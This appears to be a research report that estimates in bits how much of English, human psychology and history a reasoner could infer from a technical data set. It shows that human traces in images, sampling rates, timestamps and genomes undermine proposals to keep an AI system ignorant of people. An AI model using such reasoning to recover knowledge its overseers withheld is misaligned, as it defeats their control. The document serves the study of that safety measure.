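In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared the words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They represented each word by its position in a space computed from its language's Wikipedia. For each pair of languages, they found a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the word's translation in the other. English "beautiful", for example, lies near "colourful", "love" and "delicate", but French "beau" is much farther from the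 French words for these. A word's alignment is the correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over both directions of comparison.

No word can be expected to reach an alignment score of 1, because two collections of text differ even within one language. English compared with English averaged 0.53. By that standard, "food" at 0.42 and "dog" at 0.37 did well, while "feather" and "branch" reached only 0.12. The best aligned words were those for numbers, units of time and close relatives, at 0.49 to 0.84. Once a culture has adopted base ten, arithmetic fixes how "five" relates to "ten", so a reasoner that knew the base could work out those relations without being told. It wouldn't be able to work out the Danish word for 70, "halvfjerds", which comes from an old way of counting in twenties and means three and a half twenties.

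Thompson and colleagues found that concrete words did not align better than abstract ones, but *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, a 2023 study of 35 languages, found that concrete meanings vary less. Both studies found that meanings differ more between cultures that are further apart. In Thompson and colleagues' data, cultural similarity predicted alignment even after they allowed for distance and common ancestry.

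Thompson and colleagues also repeated the comparison using words that have several meanings, and like Youn and colleagues they found no effect of culture. Both findings can hold, because speakers everywhere may extend words in similar ways but use the resulting senses with very different frequency. The measure based on usage is more relevant here because it agreed better with people's judgements of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, and because the estimate of 300 bits a word also places words in a space computed from usage.

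If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of r between them corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information. By this formula, "dog" carries 45 per cent as much information from one language to another as the average word does between two collections of English, and "feather" carries 4 per cent (calculated here). These shares are rough. Contact between the languages, most of them from northern Eurasia, makes the shares too high as a guide to what an outsider could derive, and faults in the word positions make them too low.

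### Testing the universals of grammar

Linguists have proposed far more universals for grammar than for vocabulary. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 of them on Grambank, a database of the grammar of 2,430 languages. Each is a claim that languages with one feature tend to have another. In one of the best known, the linguist Joseph Greenberg observed that languages with subject-object-verb order usually put words like "on" and "with" after the noun.

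Before any correction for ancestry and geography, the data supported 174 of the 191 claims. But languages inherit features from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours, so a hundred related languages may provide very few independent cases. After the researchers corrected for this, the data supported 89 claims. Of these, 60 (31 per cent of the original 191) also passed a test of whether the paired features had tended to change together along the family tree of the world's languages.

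Claims that a rarer feature implies a more common one of the same kind held up most often, in 24 of 30 cases. For example, no language has a special form for two of a thing unless it also has a plural. Of the claims that link one word order to another, 24 of 65 held up. Only 8 of the 72 claims that link word order to some other part of grammar held up, as did 4 of the remaining 24, which were of mixed types.

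The surviving combinations evolved repeatedly in different families and regions, which suggests that common pressures push languages towards them. Verkerk and colleagues can't tell from their data which pressures these are, but the answer affects how much the reasoner could work out. Any language has to show who did what to whom, and either word order or verb endings can do this, so the reasoner could infer a trade-off between the two from the nature of communication. It couldn't infer a preference that comes from the way human brains process phrases unless it knew about human brains.

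Grammatical universals save few bits. A universal of the form "if a language has X, it also has Y" rules out one of the four combinations of two yes-or-no features. If all four were equally likely beforehand, that saves log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, so 60 universals without exceptions would save about 25 bits. Even if each one completely settled a feature, the total would be 60 bits (calculated here). Real universals have exceptions and overlap a good deal, so they would save less. Outsiders have a better chance of deriving some of the grammar than any other part of language, but grammar takes almost no bits to specify.

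### Innate traits and accidents of history

A reasoner could infer some of human nature from biology, since similar traits sometimes evolve more than once, as eyes with lenses did in octopuses and vertebrates. It could expect an animal that moves about to feel something like hunger and pain, and an animal with helpless young to look after them.

Working out human traits without being told them is much easier for someone who already knows the answer. Crows are clever and have long childhoods and social lives, but octopuses are also clever, and they live mostly alone and never meet their mothers, so these traits can't be reliably inferred from intelligence alone. As an illustration calculated here, suppose human nature came down to 1,000 independent yes-or-no traits, and a reasoner predicted 80 per cent of them correctly. It would still lack 722 of the 1,000 bits, because it wouldn't know which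 predictions were wrong.

Even less of history could be worked out. The names of kings, the borders of countries and the seven-day week depended on events that could have gone differently. Deriving them from physics would require a complete record of some earlier state of the world, which would take far more bits than the facts themselves. Placing one event on the right day in the last 5,000 years takes about 21 bits, so 10,000 dates take 208,000 bits, or 26 kilobytes (calculated here). That is a small amount, but almost none of it could be worked out without being told.

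### A ledger for English

The table illustrates this with the best guess of 12.5 million bits for English. It was calculated for this report, and the shares are assumptions.

| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) | Derivable on low assumptions | Derivable on high assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 750 | 0 | 150 (20%) |
| Wordforms | 400,000 | 1,200 (0.3%) | 20,000 (5%) |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 480,000 (4%) | 5,400,000 (45%) |
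| Word frequency | 80,000 | 8,000 (10%) | 40,000 (50%) |
| Syntax | 697 | 25 (4%) | 350 (50%) |
| **Total** | 12,481,447 | 489,225 (4%) | 5,460,500 (44%) |

The low assumptions treat every meaning like "feather" and the high ones treat every meaning like "dog". For wordforms, the low figure is the saving Pimentel and colleagues measured, and the high one adds a generous allowance for other tendencies, such as common words being short. Word frequency is partly derivable because anyone who knows what the words mean can guess that people mention water more often than accordions. The phoneme estimate already takes the range of human hearing as given, so knowing physics would save little more.

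The reasoner still has to learn between 7 and 12 million bits, or roughly 0.9 to 1.5 megabytes. Almost all the uncertainty is in the row for meanings, and one could easily argue for figures outside this range. For example, someone who thinks the world divides into natural categories might put the derivable share of meanings at 90 per cent.

Even if the reasoner could derive all 40,000 concepts that English has words for, it would still need 400,000 bits for the wordforms and 553,809 bits to match each form to its concept. Together these come to about 950,000 bits, or 119 kilobytes (calculated here). The reasoner could work out hardly any of those bits, because meaning predicts so little about sound.

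### What a technical corpus contains about people

A terabyte of measurements holds 8 trillion bits, about 640,000 times the estimate for English (calculated here). It would hold enough information to work out English if one bit in 640,000 concerned the language and none of those bits repeated each other. The size of a dataset alone therefore seldom rules out working something out from it, and what matters is how many of its bits concern people.

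If the technical corpus includes textbooks, it already contains human language written by people, so the question hardly arises. At a maximum of 4.75 bits a character, 12.5 million bits would take at least 440,000 words of text (calculated here), or a handful of books. A few physics books would miss most of the vocabulary, but a large scientific library would include a good deal of it. The library would also contain some evidence of social life, such as acknowledgements, jokes and complaints about rival laboratories.

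Someone who wanted a corpus without information about people would therefore have to remove the prose and keep only numbers, formulas and images. Even these contain human traces. An ordinary digital image stores three numbers for each point, one for each kind of colour receptor in the human eye. Sound files often store 44,100 samples a second, enough to capture frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, a little above the limit of human hearing. Timestamps on laboratory readings would show that people took fewer readings at night and on two days out of every seven.

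A patient reasoner could learn a lot from clues like these, but each one provides only a few bits. Ten thousand of them at 5 bits each would come to 50,000 bits, less than half a per cent of the estimate for English (illustrative figures, calculated here). They would also mostly concern bodies and routines, and a reasoner could not work out a word like "accordion" from a sampling rate.

### A human genome in the data

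A single file, the human genome, could greatly increase the information about people in a biology data set. Its functional part, perhaps tens of megabytes, is all about people and is the most concentrated source on human biology and innate traits that a data set without prose could plausibly include.

A reasoner could easily use some of the information in the genome. It could compare human genes with those of well-studied animals to work out that people have three colour pigments, as well as what they can digest and which animals are their closest relatives. Working out a newborn's tendencies from the genome would be vastly harder, and the computation might be infeasible even if the genome contained all the necessary information.

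The genome would reveal almost nothing about English, however much computing power the reasoner had. Children with nearly identical genomes grow up speaking whatever they hear around them. A genome contains clues to a person's ancestry, and so to which language they are likely to speak, but the reasoner has no descriptions of languages to match those clues to.

If someone deleted the human genome from the data set but left the chimpanzee genome, the reasoner would lack only the 37 megabytes or so of differences between them, most of which probably don't matter. Even if someone also removed the chimpanzee genome, the mouse and macaque genomes would fill in much of the gap. Data on proteins, cell cultures and drug trials also often come from humans. Keeping a system ignorant of human biology, as Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal might require, would mean removing a large part of biology from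 its data.

### How many bits a rough picture takes

All these comparisons treat a language as either known or unknown, but a reasoner might get by with an approximation. Shannon's 1948 paper already considered how many bits are needed to describe a source when the receiver can tolerate some error. In rate-distortion theory, which grew out of this work, the rate is the smallest number of bits that will do, and the distortion is the average error the receiver accepts.

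The true/false test, where a score of 75 per cent takes only 0.19 bits a question, was one example. For a quantity that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a typical error of d, the rate is

log₂(σ/d)

This has the same form as the corrected formula for word meanings, so the estimate of 12 million bits depends on a choice of precision. It assumes that learning a word halves the learner's uncertainty in each of 300 dimensions. Other choices give very different totals for 40,000 words (calculated here).

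| Error that remains, as a share of the original spread | Bits per word | Bits for all meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46 | 1.8 million |
| 75% | 125 | 5.0 million |
| 50% | 300 | 12.0 million |
| 25% | 600 | 24.0 million |

The roughest version takes 46 bits a word, less than a sixth of the 312 bits in the full estimate, and is still enough in principle to tell 40,000 known meanings apart. A learner who knows fewer words also needs fewer bits. At 312 bits a word, a vocabulary of 2,000 words takes 624,000 bits and would cover most everyday conversation.

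The same theory limits what a reasoner can learn from a poor corpus. If a data set carried a million bits about English meanings, and the reasoner spread them evenly over the vocabulary, 94 per cent of the original uncertainty in each dimension would remain. If the reasoner concentrated them on fewer words, they would fix about 3,300 words to the standard of the best guess (calculated here). Which use is better depends on the purpose. A rough picture would be enough to predict that people will want to eat, but it would be a poor basis for using great power to pursue what people want, if Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile.

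### What a few frames can reveal

Yudkowsky has made the best-known case that a clever enough reasoner needs very little evidence. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a thinker like Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one every 1.005 seconds and each by a factor of exactly 256, and the world's scientists recognise a message in binary code.

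According to the summary in a later rerun of the story on the forum LessWrong, the point is that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still extremely inefficient. A huge team studying such a message bit by bit could deduce something like Galileo's law of gravity from one or two frames of a picture. This would be like the first human who saw an apple fall realising at once that the distance it falls grows with the square of the time.

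Three frames of a falling apple are too few to establish that its acceleration is constant. Constant acceleration has three unknowns (the starting height, the starting speed and the acceleration itself), and some choice of these will fit any three frames. The fourth frame is therefore the first that can test the law. If the picture is sharp enough to locate the apple to one part in a thousand, each further frame provides at most 10 bits. Suppose the law takes 50 bits to write down. Separating it from all the other laws of that length would then take at least five testing frames, or eight frames in total (illustrative figures, calculated here).

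But eight frames of video last about a quarter of a second, so Yudkowsky is right about the general scale. A single frame may also contain other evidence about gravity, such as a bending branch or the flat surface of a pond. The team doesn't know at first that the message is a picture, how much time passes between frames or whether something other than gravity is acting on the apple. These unknowns add tens or hundreds of bits to the problem, while a picture has millions.

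The story works because the laws of physics have short descriptions. Observers can infer a 50-bit law from a glimpse, but they can't infer a vocabulary of 950,000 arbitrary bits that way, however intelligent they are.

Human psychology is harder to work out, and much depends on how reliably evolution produces similar minds. From one photograph of a street, the reasoner might infer the strength of gravity, the composition of the air, and that the inhabitants walk upright and see three colours, but many kinds of mind could fit those facts. If nearly every intelligent social species develops envy, grief and friendship, a few more clues might be enough to identify ours. Otherwise, the reasoner would have to choose among an enormous number of candidates, and could easily settle on a plausible species that doesn't exist.

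The senders of the message could also have sent a language. At one bit every 1.005 seconds, the 12.5 million bits for English would take 145 days to arrive. On the high assumptions in the ledger, receivers who had worked out everything they could in advance would still have to watch the stars for 82 days (calculated here).
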